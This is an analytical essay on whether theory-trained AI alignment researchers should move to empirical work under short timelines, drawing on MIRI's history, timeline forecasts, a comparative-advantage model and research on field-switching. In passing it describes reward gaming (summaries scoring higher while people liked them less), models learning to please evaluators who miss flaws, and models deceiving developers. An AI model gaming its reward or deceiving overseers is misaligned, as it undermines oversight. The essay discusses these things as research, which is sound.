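# Should theory-trained alignment researchers move to empirical work when timelines look short?

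## Theory-trained researchers and the case for moving to experiments

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and some of them are mathematicians. Suppose one of these mathematicians works on proofs about idealised reasoning systems. She expects that within about three years AI will be able to do most human intellectual work, but her research programme will probably take ten. She can carry on, hoping for an early breakthrough or more time than she expects. Or she can learn to run experiments on existing AI models, where a result may take weeks, though she would start as a beginner among people with years of practice.

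Other *theory-trained researchers* face the same decision. These are people whose main skill is proof, formal modelling or conceptual analysis, including philosophers and theoretical computer scientists. The pressure on them comes from *short timelines*, the view that AI able to do most human intellectual work, including AI research itself, is likely within a few years. People who hold this view still disagree about what a theorist should do, because they disagree about what theory and experiments can each deliver, and how soon.

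### What the work consists of

*Theoretical alignment research* proceeds mainly by definitions, theorems and arguments. One example is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published in 2016. Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. A computer can store a full definition of π without having computed some very distant digit, so it needs a sensible way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has neither proved nor refuted.

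Garrabrant's group treated those probabilities as market prices. On each day *n*, an algorithm posts a price P*ₙ*(φ), between 0 and 1, for a logical sentence φ. A share in φ pays 1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the traders are computer programs that buy and sell at the posted prices. A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of "true" and "false" that a theorem prover has not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these values can rise without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The main theorem is that some algorithm posts prices that no trader running in polynomial time (roughly, no reasonably fast trader) can exploit. As a result, the prices converge to consistent probabilities, and the algorithm learns many mathematical patterns before it has proofs of them. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, which its inventors never intended.

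Theoretical research in this sense includes *conceptual research*, which looks for the right definitions before there is anything to prove. Garrabrant and Abram Demski, also then at MIRI, mapped out a large area of it in 2018, which they called embedded agency. Textbook decision theory places the agent outside the world it acts on, like a player at a video game. A real AI system is part of the world it must model, is smaller than that world, and can reason about its own code. This causes trouble, for example, when a program has to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill by searching for proofs of statements such as "if I take the ten, I get ten dollars". In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false, so if the program takes the five, then "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true. Some versions of the program can prove that statement with a valid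 self-referential argument based on Löb's theorem, and then take the five because of it. The program lacks a usable definition of what *would* happen if it acted otherwise, and nobody has yet found one that works in general.

Both projects belong to *agent foundations*, the branch of theoretical alignment research about what goals, beliefs and decisions are for an idealised reasoning system.

*Empirical alignment research* trains, tests or inspects actual models and learns from the results. In 2020, a team at OpenAI asked people which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better. The team trained one model to predict those choices, then trained a second model to write summaries that the first would score highly. People preferred these summaries to ones written by humans. The team also deliberately trained further than it needed to, and the predicted scores kept rising while people liked the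 summaries less. A theorist could have guessed that a model would eventually learn to write summaries that scored well but served readers badly, but finding out how much training that took required an experiment. The experiment also required computing power, software engineering and a large supply of human judgements, which a career in logic doesn't prepare a researcher to organise.

### How theory moved to the margin

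Theory was once near the centre of the field. According to its January strategy update (MIRI, 2024), MIRI started in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, took up the alignment problem around 2003, and focused on agent foundations from 2013. Alignment research outside MIRI was just beginning in 2013, so MIRI's choice of problems did a good deal to shape what newcomers thought the subject was.

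In 2017 MIRI turned most of its effort to a new, engineering-heavy programme. It sought a new basis for building AI that people could align, one that would not depend on gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction by which current models learn. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the programme had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the institute's main work. His verdict did not apply to agent foundations. That team kept its size in the period that followed, although MIRI made no effort to expand it.

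The team's time at MIRI ended in June 2024 because, according to MIRI's newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky had grown steadily more pessimistic about such work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Senior staff considered giving the team a new focus, or housing it as a separate group with its own restricted funding, but decided to part ways. Garrabrant and others continued as independent researchers. Demski had been unemployed for a little over a month when he wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). He had spent much of his research time that year on the decision, and then on grant applications and job searches.

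These statements give some reason to think that theory produces results too late, because they come from people who knew the work well, had sponsored it for a decade and had every reason to want it to succeed. MIRI's staff also had somewhat longer timelines at the time than the mathematician has. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate for human-level AI was nine years away. If Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that theory could deliver on roughly that schedule, there is more reason to doubt that it could deliver within the mathematician's three years.

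They are poor evidence for taking up experiments, though, because MIRI, which considered theory slow, had an equally low opinion of empirical work. MIRI's leaders moved the institute's main effort to policy and public communication because they had become pessimistic that technical alignment research of any kind would succeed unless governments gave the field more time. Soares and Yudkowsky held that humanity, at its present level of ability, should not be attempting technical alignment at all. By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) was calling an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely without an international effort to suspend frontier AI research.

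Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote to the January update. Thiergart thought MIRI had more to offer in the medium to long term through research than through public communication, and wanted it to hire more empirical researchers and do technical work that regulators could use. MIRI would also have used its agent foundations experience to produce frameworks for safety standards, so the proposal still included a role for theory.

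A commenter on the January update also objected that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar starting assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem couldn't be solved. The same commenter argued that conceptual progress is often invisible until it arrives suddenly, as it did with Einstein and Darwin. That is a fair point about what theory can do, but it gives little help to someone who has three years and can't plan when a breakthrough will come.

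Another reader asked why an institute that wants a pause in AI development would drop the research that a pause is supposed to make time for. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that the leadership had too little hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, though Bensinger thought it was a net good that the work existed. In a discussion of the institute's fundraising a year later, an employee of MIRI (2025), speaking personally, still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. These views can both be right, because a research programme that produces good ideas for ten years may still be unlikely to finish in the next three.

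### Cotra's exchange on theory and experiment

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the case for experiments bluntly in comments on the forum LessWrong in 2022. She expected the vast majority of the technical work needed to reduce the risk of an AI takeover to be empirical, whether measured by hours of labour or by share of the eventual credit. She was sceptical of most theoretical alignment research she had seen. Her main exception was the Alignment Research Center, a theory group that, as she disclosed, her husband had founded. She also thought there was much less good empirical work than there could be, partly because many of the people doing it did not share her view of where the danger lay.

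Even if alignment needed theory most in 2022, she expected that to change, as in older sciences. She compared the optics done before 1800 with all the optics done since, and computer science before 1970 with computer science after. The steam engine fits the pattern. Thomas Newcomen had one working in 1712, and Sadi Carnot's account of what limits such engines appeared in 1824. Steam engineers could wait for the theory, but a theory of alignment may come too late to use if it arrives even a few years after powerful AI. This is why some theorists want to develop theory before the evidence arrives.

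Cotra responded most fully to the point that theoretical work had supplied the arguments for why alignment is hard, presumably including her own reasons for ranking it among the world's priorities. She granted that the early writers deserved outsized credit for raising the alarm, and compared them to founding chief executives, who tend to hold about a tenth of the shares once their companies have grown large. But she distinguished describing a problem from trying to solve it. She counted the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, as a description, and valued it much more than logical induction and embedded agency, which she counted as attempted solutions.

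Cotra seems right that theory's past contributions do not settle the matter. The arguments that established the problem already exist, so the mathematician has to ask what her next three years of theory would add. The distinction between describing the problem and solving it is harder to apply in advance. The other side of the exchange mentioned work on inner optimisation, the possibility that training gives a model goals that differ from the ones it was trained on. That work was also theory, and it gave experimenters something new to look for years after the founding arguments.

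The same critic also complained, more harshly, that five years of empirical alignment research had mostly made AI more capable and had done almost nothing for alignment outside the study of models' inner workings. The critic thought, without much confidence, that OpenAI's summarisation research had probably been bad for the world. Another comment defended such research because it builds technique, tools and know-how inside the companies that will train the dangerous models, even if the papers seldom change anyone's picture of the problem. A well-designed management process similarly improves a firm without teaching outsiders any economics. If this is right, it matters where a researcher who switches ends up working, because the know-how helps only the people who have it.

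In a more recent exchange on the same forum, a participant with some sympathy for MIRI's early outlook wrote that technical safety work had become surprisingly good in the past two or three years, and that those who bet on aligning ordinary neural networks had been proved right. The work that seemed real to her was mostly mathematical, including singular learning theory, which studies the geometry of how models learn, and causal definitions of an agent. A defender of agent foundations replied that none of it required hands-on work with language models. Part of the progress she praised may therefore have come from mathematicians.

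### How short the time may be

Forecasts of powerful AI vary by decades, partly because people forecast different things. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and forecasts of AI progress, uses a milestone called the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

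In August the AI Futures Project published a simple version of the reasoning. It defines *u* as the factor by which AI speeds up coding and assumes that *u* − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that *u* was 2, that *u* − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to *u* = 20. Then *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of about May 2028. The doubling time is uncertain, however. Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic suggested around three and a half months after a correction, which would make the date six months earlier, in November 2027.

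By November the group had revised its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. They define that milestone as roughly the point where a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR's range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, so the new forecast depends on a rather uncertain estimate.

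The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, is at the other end of the range. Its much broader milestone is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, had a median of 2047.

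Different definitions explain only part of this gap. AI could take over research at one company years before it outdoes nearly every lawyer and accountant at a tolerable price. But the forecasting team Sentinel asked its members about a harder milestone than the panel's, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, and their median forecast was 2039, assuming no catastrophe and no slowdown. That is earlier than the panel's date for its easier milestone, so the forecasters really do disagree about the pace of AI progress. The panel also answered before the autumn's evidence. While its survey was still open, a new model came within half an hour of the task length, on METR's measure, that the panel's experts and superforecasters expected for the end of 2026.

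The mathematician's three years are therefore a little longer than AI Futures now expects and far shorter than the panel's median. The milestone that matters most to her is AI that does research better than people do, because it could take over the programme she is trying to finish. AI that writes all of a company's code would change how she works. The shortest forecasts also leave out a deliberate slowdown, so if she thinks one is possible, she may have more time than they suggest.

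### The argument for switching

Set out in full, the case that she should move to experiments has five premises.

1. Time is short: AI able to do most human intellectual work, including AI research, will probably arrive within a few years.
2. Theoretical alignment research will pay off too late to affect how people build and control that AI.
3. Empirical alignment research will pay off in time.
4. Theory-trained researchers who switch will soon be productive at experiments.
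5. The field loses little when they leave theory.

Premise 1 is an assumption here, but the other four need testing, and support for them is uneven. MIRI's leaders hold something close to premise 2 and reject premise 3. Cotra's comments back premise 3 and lend some support to premise 2, but they concern what the field as a whole needs, and a field can need many more experiments yet gain very little from a logician's first attempts at running them. On premise 4, she offered only an impression that people who share her view of the problem seem to do better work when they do it empirically, and those people aren't necessarily trained theorists.

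The premises also affect one another. Premise 5 depends on how many people leave, because the field loses less when the tenth theorist leaves than when the last one does. Premise 2 assumes that human researchers must finish the theory themselves before powerful AI arrives, and it weakens if governments impose a pause or if AI systems can continue unfinished work.

Premises 1 and 4 are in tension. A short horizon makes theory look slow, but it also leaves less time to make up for the time spent retraining. If the mathematician needs nine months to become useful at experiments (a figure chosen only for illustration), that is a quarter of a three-year horizon but less than a twelfth of a ten-year one. If the horizon is short enough, she would finish retraining with no time left to use it. Shorter timelines therefore strengthen the case for switching only up to a point, which depends on how fast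 she learns.

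## What comparative advantage implies when time is limited

Comparative advantage can't show by itself that theory is worth doing. The term has an exact meaning in economics, narrower than "what I'm good at". The mathematician may have spent years learning to prove things, and plenty of other people may already be able to train models. It's natural to conclude that her comparative advantage lies in theory, but this doesn't settle whether she should switch to empirical work.

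### Ana and Ben

Suppose that in a year Ana can produce either 6 units of theory or 4 units of empirical work, while Ben can produce either 1 unit of theory or 2 of empirical work. The numbers are invented, and a unit is a fixed amount of research of that kind. Ana has an *absolute advantage* in both activities, since she can produce more than Ben in either. A person has a *comparative advantage* in an activity if they give up less of other valuable output to produce a unit of it than others would. Ana gives up two-thirds of a unit of empirical work for each unit of theory, while Ben gives up 2 units, so Ana has a comparative advantage in theory. Ben has one in empirical work, even though Ana can produce twice as much of it.

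This matters if the field wants both theory and empirical work. With Ana on theory and Ben on experiments, they produce 6 units of theory and 2 of empirical work a year. Ana could produce those 2 empirical units herself in six months, but that would leave her time for only 3 units of theory, and Ben would add 1 by working on theory all year. Together they would produce 4 units of theory instead of 6, and the same amount of empirical work.

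People often confuse comparative advantage with *personal fit*. In *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours defines fit as how productive someone would be in a job over the long term, relative to the average among people likely to take it. Ana fits both jobs well. *Marginal value*, a third concept, is what one more person adds, given everyone already doing the work. Someone can fit a job very well and still add little by taking it, either because the job is nearly worthless or because somebody almost as good would have done it anyway.

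Now suppose that theory is worth nothing unless it is complete before powerful AI arrives, and that it won't be. Ana's comparative advantage is still in theory, because she gives up the same amount of experimental work as before to produce a unit of it. But a year of her theory now contributes nothing and a year of her experiments contributes 4 units, so she and Ben should both do experiments. In a similar example from 80,000 Hours, Carlie would have 2 units of impact in research and 7 in outreach, and Dave would have 1 and 4. Both should do outreach, for a total of 11. Dave's comparative advantage in research matters only if each role has room for just one person, because the total is then 8 units if he does research and Carlie does outreach, and 6 if they swap.

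Between these extremes, the choice depends on the value of a unit of theory, *w*ₜ, and the value of a unit of empirical work, *w*ₑ. Ana does more good in theory if 6*w*ₜ is greater than 4*w*ₑ, that is, if a unit of theory is worth more than about two-thirds of a unit of empirical work. Ben should do theory only if a unit of it is worth more than two units of empirical work. Comparative advantage therefore determines the order in which people should leave theory as its relative value falls, with Ben going first and Ana last, but it doesn't determine whether that value has fallen far enough for Ana to leave too.

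Recruiters see the same mistake outside research. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, a post about hiring at the Centre for Effective Altruism, describes candidates who are the best in the world at optimising their employer's obscure database. No charity needs that done, so they conclude that their comparative advantage is to stay in their current job. They have considered what they can do well but not whether anyone wants it. A theorist who says "I'm far better at proofs than at code" makes the same mistake unless she also has some reason to think people will use the proofs in time.

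### Adding a deadline and a year of retraining

Ana can't produce 4 units of empirical work a year from her first morning. Say that she has *D* years before powerful AI arrives, spends *r* of them retraining, and produces nothing of value while she retrains. She should switch if

4 × (*D* − *r*) × *w*ₑ > 6 × *D* × *w*ₜ.

Rearranged, this means a unit of theory must be worth less than ⅔ × (1 − *r*/*D*) of a unit of empirical work. If retraining takes a year and she has ten years left, the break-even value is 0.60. With three years left, it falls to 0.44 because retraining takes a third of her time, and with one year left it is zero.

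A shorter deadline also makes theory less valuable, so the result depends on whether the value of staying in theory falls faster than the value of moving to empirical work. Suppose a unit of theory is worth one-tenth of a unit of empirical work for every year left. With ten years left the two are worth the same, and with three years left a unit of theory is worth 0.3 units of empirical work.

| Years left | Ana switches if theory is worth less than | Assumed value of theory | Better choice |
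|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | Theory |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.2 | Experiments |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.3 | Experiments |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.5 | Experiments |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.6 | Theory |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.0 | Theory |

On these assumptions, she should switch if she has between about 1.2 and 5.4 years, and otherwise stay. The range depends heavily on how fast she learns, and if retraining takes more than twenty months, no deadline makes the switch worthwhile. This would change if unfinished theory were worth nothing, because then any time left after retraining would be a gain.

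Estimates of retraining time fall on both sides of twenty months. *AI safety technical research*, a career guide from the charity 80,000 Hours, reports that exceptionally talented people have moved into the field from other quantitative subjects, sometimes in less than a year. *Why AGI could be here soon*, a more recent 80,000 Hours primer, suggests one to three years of skill-building for people who need to reskill and can't get a job or fellowship straight away. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly the powerful AI discussed here.) A strong mathematician is probably closer to the shorter estimate. A year is a reasonable guess, and three months would be optimistic.

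The same primer says that a year spent becoming 30% more productive is "probably a good deal". By the same arithmetic, the year is worthwhile if 1.3 × (*D* − 1) is greater than *D*, which happens once *D* passes about four years and four months. 80,000 Hours has a window of four to fifteen years in mind, because it expects people to have unusually good opportunities for one to ten years after AGI arrives, while companies and governments are first deploying it. At the short end of that window, the year of training makes roughly no difference to how much someone gets done, but over most of the rest it clearly helps. Someone with only three useful years left would get less done by taking the year.

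The mathematician's useful time may not end when powerful AI arrives. If people still have work to do in the years after, she has longer to make up the time she spent retraining. But she would also have longer to finish her theory, so the extra years don't automatically make experiments the better choice.

She also doesn't know *D*. Under the schedule in the table, with a year of retraining, she produces the equivalent of 5.4 empirical units in a three-year world by staying in theory and 8 by switching. In a ten-year world, she produces 60 by staying and 36 by switching. If the ten-year world has a one-in-ten chance and the three-year world is the only alternative, that is just enough to make staying the better choice on average, although nine times out of ten switching would have produced more. I wouldn't put weight on the exact figure, which depends on an invented schedule, but if theory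 produces much more when there is plenty of time, a small chance of having that time can be enough to favor staying.

### What this model leaves out

These averages don't show how uneven research output can be. An average of six units of theory a year could mean six units every year, or a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of a result worth 600. In the second case, a researcher will most likely reach the deadline with nothing, which may be acceptable to a funder who supports many such people. The figure of 6 would also be very hard to estimate, because no one can learn much about a one-in-a-hundred chance from Ana's last few years of work. The model also assumes that she produces the full 4 units as soon as she has retrained, although scientists who move away from their earlier work tend to have less impact afterwards.

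Theorists and experimenters may also need each other. Suppose the value of research is the amount of theory multiplied by the amount of empirical work, so that either is useless alone. If Ana and Ben both do only experiments, they produce nothing of value. With Ana on theory and Ben on experiments, the value is 6 × 2 = 12, and Ana can raise it to 13.5 by spending a quarter of her year on experiments. This kind of complementarity is one of the conditions under which comparative advantage should guide a career.

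That version is exaggerated, though, because experimenters don't start each year with no theory. If the field already has 20 units of theory, two experimenters produce 20 × 6 = 120, while Ana on theory and Ben on experiments produce only 26 × 2 = 52. The choice therefore depends on whether experimenters are running out of theory they can use, which is harder to show than that they have used some in the past.

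Lastly, the model treats the choice as permanent, but Ana could return to theory, somewhat out of practice, if three years pass without powerful AI. A small chance of a long timeline is therefore a weaker reason to stay in theory. Delaying the switch is harder to make up for. If she has three years and spends the first on theory before deciding, retraining takes half of the remaining two.

### Whether another experimenter adds much

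So far *w*ₑ has been taken as given, but premise 3 of the argument for switching is a claim about its size. The premise is that empirical research will produce useful results in time. For one person's decision, this has to mean that one more empirical researcher will make a noticeable difference.

David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, disputed this in a short 2023 defence of mathematical safety research. Manheim called it "at best premature" to conclude that short timelines had made agent foundations pointless. Manheim argued that timelines were uncertain, and that even if people aligned the first human-level systems, they might have only a decade or two before much more capable ones arrived and required deeper theory. Manheim conceded that agent foundations was unlikely to lead directly to safety within a few years, and that it would be foolish to put too little effort into work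 critical to the coming decade.

The part of Manheim's argument that bears on premise 3 is about resources. Manheim accepted that theory would be a poor use of money if language model safety research were short of funding, and a poor use of people if the likely theorists were equally suited to machine learning, but thought neither was the case.

Manheim's claim that theorists are "not as well suited" to empirical work is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether they should switch. It describes Ana, who should still switch on many assumptions. With three years left, a year of retraining, and a unit of theory worth 0.3 units of empirical work, she needs to produce only 2.7 empirical units a year for the move to be worthwhile. A theorist who could manage just 2, like Ben, should stay. Manheim's argument therefore depends on *how* unsuited theorists are, which has to be judged from evidence about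 people who have actually moved.

AI coding tools let a newcomer write far more code than before, but interviewees told MATS, a programme that trains people for alignment research, that experienced engineers benefit much more from them. Junior engineers tend to accept what the AI writes without noticing when its design is bad. A logician's habit of checking arguments line by line should help, but she doesn't yet have the experience needed to spot a badly designed experiment.

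The claim about money has become much truer since 2023. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of grant-makers, records $400 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked) in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy's figures are $60 million and $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation was expected to go from nothing to $250 million. These sums cover AI safety as a whole, including policy, and some of the money may appear twice, but the increase is still very large. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving described staff time as the main limit on its impact.

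There is plenty of money for alignment research in total, but not everyone can get it. The UK's AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project and announced 60 grantees. Even so, it is now hard to argue that paying a theorist takes money away from a good experiment.

For the theorist's own decision, however, this counts against Manheim. When a field has more money than it can spend well, it lacks people's time, so an able person who moves to experiments should be worth more than before. But MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that technical organisations were specifically short of senior people who could supervise others. Each senior person could mentor only a few juniors before quality suffered, even where there was funding for more, so organisations looked for people who needed very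 little supervision.

Junior researchers are plentiful. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the evidence from spring 2026, projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would graduate from technical research fellowships that year, and many of those fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. A theorist who retrains for a year competes with these juniors, and the next candidate for a job may be nearly as good as she is. Suppose that Ana would produce 4 units a year in a job and the next candidate would produce 3.5. If that candidate does nothing useful after losing the job to Ana, Ana adds only half a unit a year by taking it, or 1 unit over two working years. She would have added 5.4 by staying in theory, on the assumptions above. If the other candidate finds an equally good place elsewhere, Ana adds the full 8 units.

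The true figure is presumably somewhere between those, depending on what kind of experimenter she becomes. Hiring organisations currently prefer what MATS calls Iterators, who quickly run experiments within an existing research programme. Most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected Connectors, who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the routine experimenting. An earlier MATS report, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), described Connectors as strong conceptual thinkers who can bridge theory and experiment and who take a long time to develop. That sounds much more like a theorist who has learned some machine learning than a fast programmer. If the forecast is right, the mathematician would be unwise to spend a year becoming an average Iterator, because demand would be falling as she finished.

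I'd treat that forecast with some caution. It rests on interview impressions, and when a reader asked how well the 2024 report's predictions had held up, MATS hadn't formally checked. Theorists could also move into work other than experiments. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026 that more technical researchers "would still be great", but that many of the organisations 80,000 Hours surveyed named operations as their biggest shortage. Communications was another shortage. Some theorists might do more good by managing researchers than by running experiments, and good research managers don't have to be great researchers.

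### Legible and illegible problems

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, raised a more radical doubt about empirical work. He calls a safety problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and so are unlikely to deploy an AI while it looks unsolved. *Illegible* problems are obscure, hard to grasp, or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well deploy an AI without solving them.

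If that is right, solving a legible problem removes an obstacle to deployment and so brings the date forward, leaving less time for the illegible problems. Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for preventing an existential catastrophe. Making an illegible problem legible would be almost as good as solving it, since leaders would then wait for a solution. Dai had the idea after feeling inexplicably bad on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment.

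In terms of Ana's model, *D* would depend on what she does. Suppose that 300 people are working on illegible problems and her experiments bring deployment forward by one working day. Together they lose 300 working days, more than she works in a year. A day is a lot for one researcher to shift a company's schedule, and most experiments surely don't shift it at all. But even an effect that small could cancel out her contribution.

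Dai's examples of legible problems are AI systems that help people build biological weapons on request or that express a wish to cause human extinction. Illegible problems are harder to illustrate because most readers will think they aren't real. Dai listed some in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), including the possibility that AI systems able to coordinate extremely well would concentrate resources and power. Another is that AI systems may need to be competent at philosophy before people can safely rely on them for alignment research.

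Several commenters disputed the assumption that leaders will delay deployment over legible problems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders deploy anyway, solving the problems they can see doesn't bring deployment forward, and it makes the deployed systems safer. Dai answered that the argument then applies to whichever safety problems would delay a release. The argument remains valid on that reading, but it covers much less empirical work, and nobody in the exchange established how much.

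Another objection was that a problem is often easiest to work on once it is clear, because researchers can then reproduce it in a model and test remedies. On this view, the most useful time to work may be shortly before AI becomes dangerous. The same commenter doubted that Anthropic would slow down if its written guidelines for how its models should behave were worse, so Carlsmith could improve them without speeding the company up. I find this persuasive for work that improves a system but isn't required for its release.

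Work on legible problems may also be needed before researchers can solve harder ones. Dai attributed to Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, the argument that researchers may have to learn to align today's models before they can align much more capable ones. Dai asked in response whether there are still less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. One commenter went further and argued that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. The main example was training on human judgements, the method OpenAI used on its summaries. This training can teach a model to produce what people approve of when they can't see what is wrong.

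Working on illegible problems also carries a risk, since some are illegible because they are confused or unimportant. A sceptical commenter worried that Dai would draw scarce talent from urgent work into navel-gazing. Others thought that people could leave many of the philosophical questions until they had AI that accepts correction, or let AI answer them. Dai's list includes a reply to the second suggestion: AI that is bad at philosophy would be a poor choice for the job.

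None of this is a general argument for theory. A theorem about idealised reasoners is illegible to most company leaders, and proving it needn't make any danger clearer to them. An experiment in which a model deceives its developers may be much more effective at that. Another commenter recalled a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling untrustworthy AI, and read it as advice to choose problems that AI companies aren't yet working on but will recognise by the time they deploy transformative AI. An experimenter who follows that advice is doing roughly what Dai wants. So the distinction gives the mathematician a reason to be choosy about which experiments she would run, and a reason to keep doing theory only if her work could expose or explain a danger that others are missing.

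### The advice to do theory

Standard career advice still points people like Ana towards theory. In its guide to technical safety careers, 80,000 Hours tells readers with a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science that they will probably be a good fit for theoretical alignment research. One sign is that they could have got into a top-ten doctoral programme in either subject. However, the charity warns that theory has fewer jobs, and it mentions the reverse of Ana's route, leading empirical research first and moving to theory afterwards.

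Parts of the guide are dated. Its estimate that about 300 people work on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI is from 2022, it describes theory hiring "as of 2023", and it calls it plausible that transformative AI will arrive by the end of the 2030s. It also advises that whether to do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines, because differences in personal fit usually matter more than the delay.

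Starting a PhD was reasonable with sixteen years to go. A five-year PhD would leave eleven, and even if the student did nothing useful during it, it would make up for the lost time if it made her about 45% more productive afterwards. With three years to go, she would still be a student when the deadline arrived. 80,000 Hours points out that students can do useful research during a PhD and can drop out if they learn that time is short. Those are good reasons for current students not to panic, but weaker reasons to start a PhD.

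80,000 Hours has since shortened its own timelines, announcing in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was plausible, which it said was much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it asked readers to consider shortening their "impact-payoff horizons", the time they expect to wait before their work does any good. Its primer for people who think AGI could arrive before 2030 recommends machine learning engineering for technical safety research. The primer doesn't mention mathematical theory by name, but it does include research in "any area that might be relevant", even philosophy.

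So 80,000 Hours seems to have written its advice to strong mathematicians with longer timelines in mind, and more for people choosing a speciality than for those who already have one. Even in the more recent conversation with Qureshi, Todd set out three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline.

The older guide's emphasis on fit still holds under a short deadline if the differences in fit are large enough. The primer suggests that people can probably achieve at least ten times more in a path that suits them very well. Suppose Ana could produce only 0.6 units of empirical work a year instead of 4. With three years left, one of which she would spend retraining, she should stay in theory unless a unit of it is worth less than 7% of a unit of empirical work. At her original 4 units a year, the threshold is 44%.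 Whether the mathematician is more like the original Ana or this one depends on how much researchers lose when they change field.

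## How scientists perform after changing field

When researchers move far from their earlier work, the papers they publish next usually have less impact, a drop that Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) call the *pivot penalty*. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, they measured how far 25.8 million papers were from their authors' earlier work and compared the papers' citations. This finding bears directly on premise 4 of the argument for switching, that theorists who take up experiments will soon be productive at them.

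### Measuring the distance

For each author, Hill and colleagues counted how often a new paper cites each journal, and how often the author's papers from the previous three years cited it. If **a** and **b** are the two lists of counts, the size of the pivot is

1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

or one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The result is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if the two lists have no journal in common. An author who used to cite journals A and B equally, and now cites A and C equally, has made a pivot of 0.5. A paper with several authors gets their average.

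Three COVID-19 papers from 2020 illustrate the scale. A virologist who had already studied a related coronavirus in camels had a pivot score of 0.18. A researcher who moved from HIV and influenza vaccines to a coronavirus vaccine scored 0.51. A researcher who moved from modelling urban crime to writing about the difficulty of forecasting the epidemic scored 0.95. A logician's first paper on training language models would presumably score about as high. But the crime modeller's mathematics may have carried over better than 0.95 suggests, because a list of journals shows what someone reads, not which skills they use.

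Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Average citations were about 30% above the norm for the field and year for the smallest pivots, and about 55% below it for the largest. Even among the most-cited papers, small pivots were three to seven times as common as large ones, whether the cut-off was the top tenth or the top thousandth.

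Few people who change field go from a pivot of 0 to a pivot of 1, because most researchers' papers already vary. When researchers entered a new field, out of 22 broad ones, their average pivot rose from about 0.5 to about 0.7. Going by the overall pattern, that rise lowers the chance of a hit by about two percentage points, or roughly 40%. This is a better first guess for the mathematician than the drop from 7.4% to 2.2%, although moving from logic to machine learning is probably a bigger change than most.

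Some of the penalty reflects who pivots, since people who often change subject may already be weaker or less settled researchers. Hill and colleagues examined a sample of papers from 2005 to 2010. Across all the papers, a full pivot, from 0 to 1, went with a hit rate 7.5 percentage points lower. The gap shrank to 4.1 points when they compared papers by the same person, and to 3.1 points when those papers were also in the same journal. So nearly half of the raw gap comes from differences between people, and part of the rest from where their papers appear.

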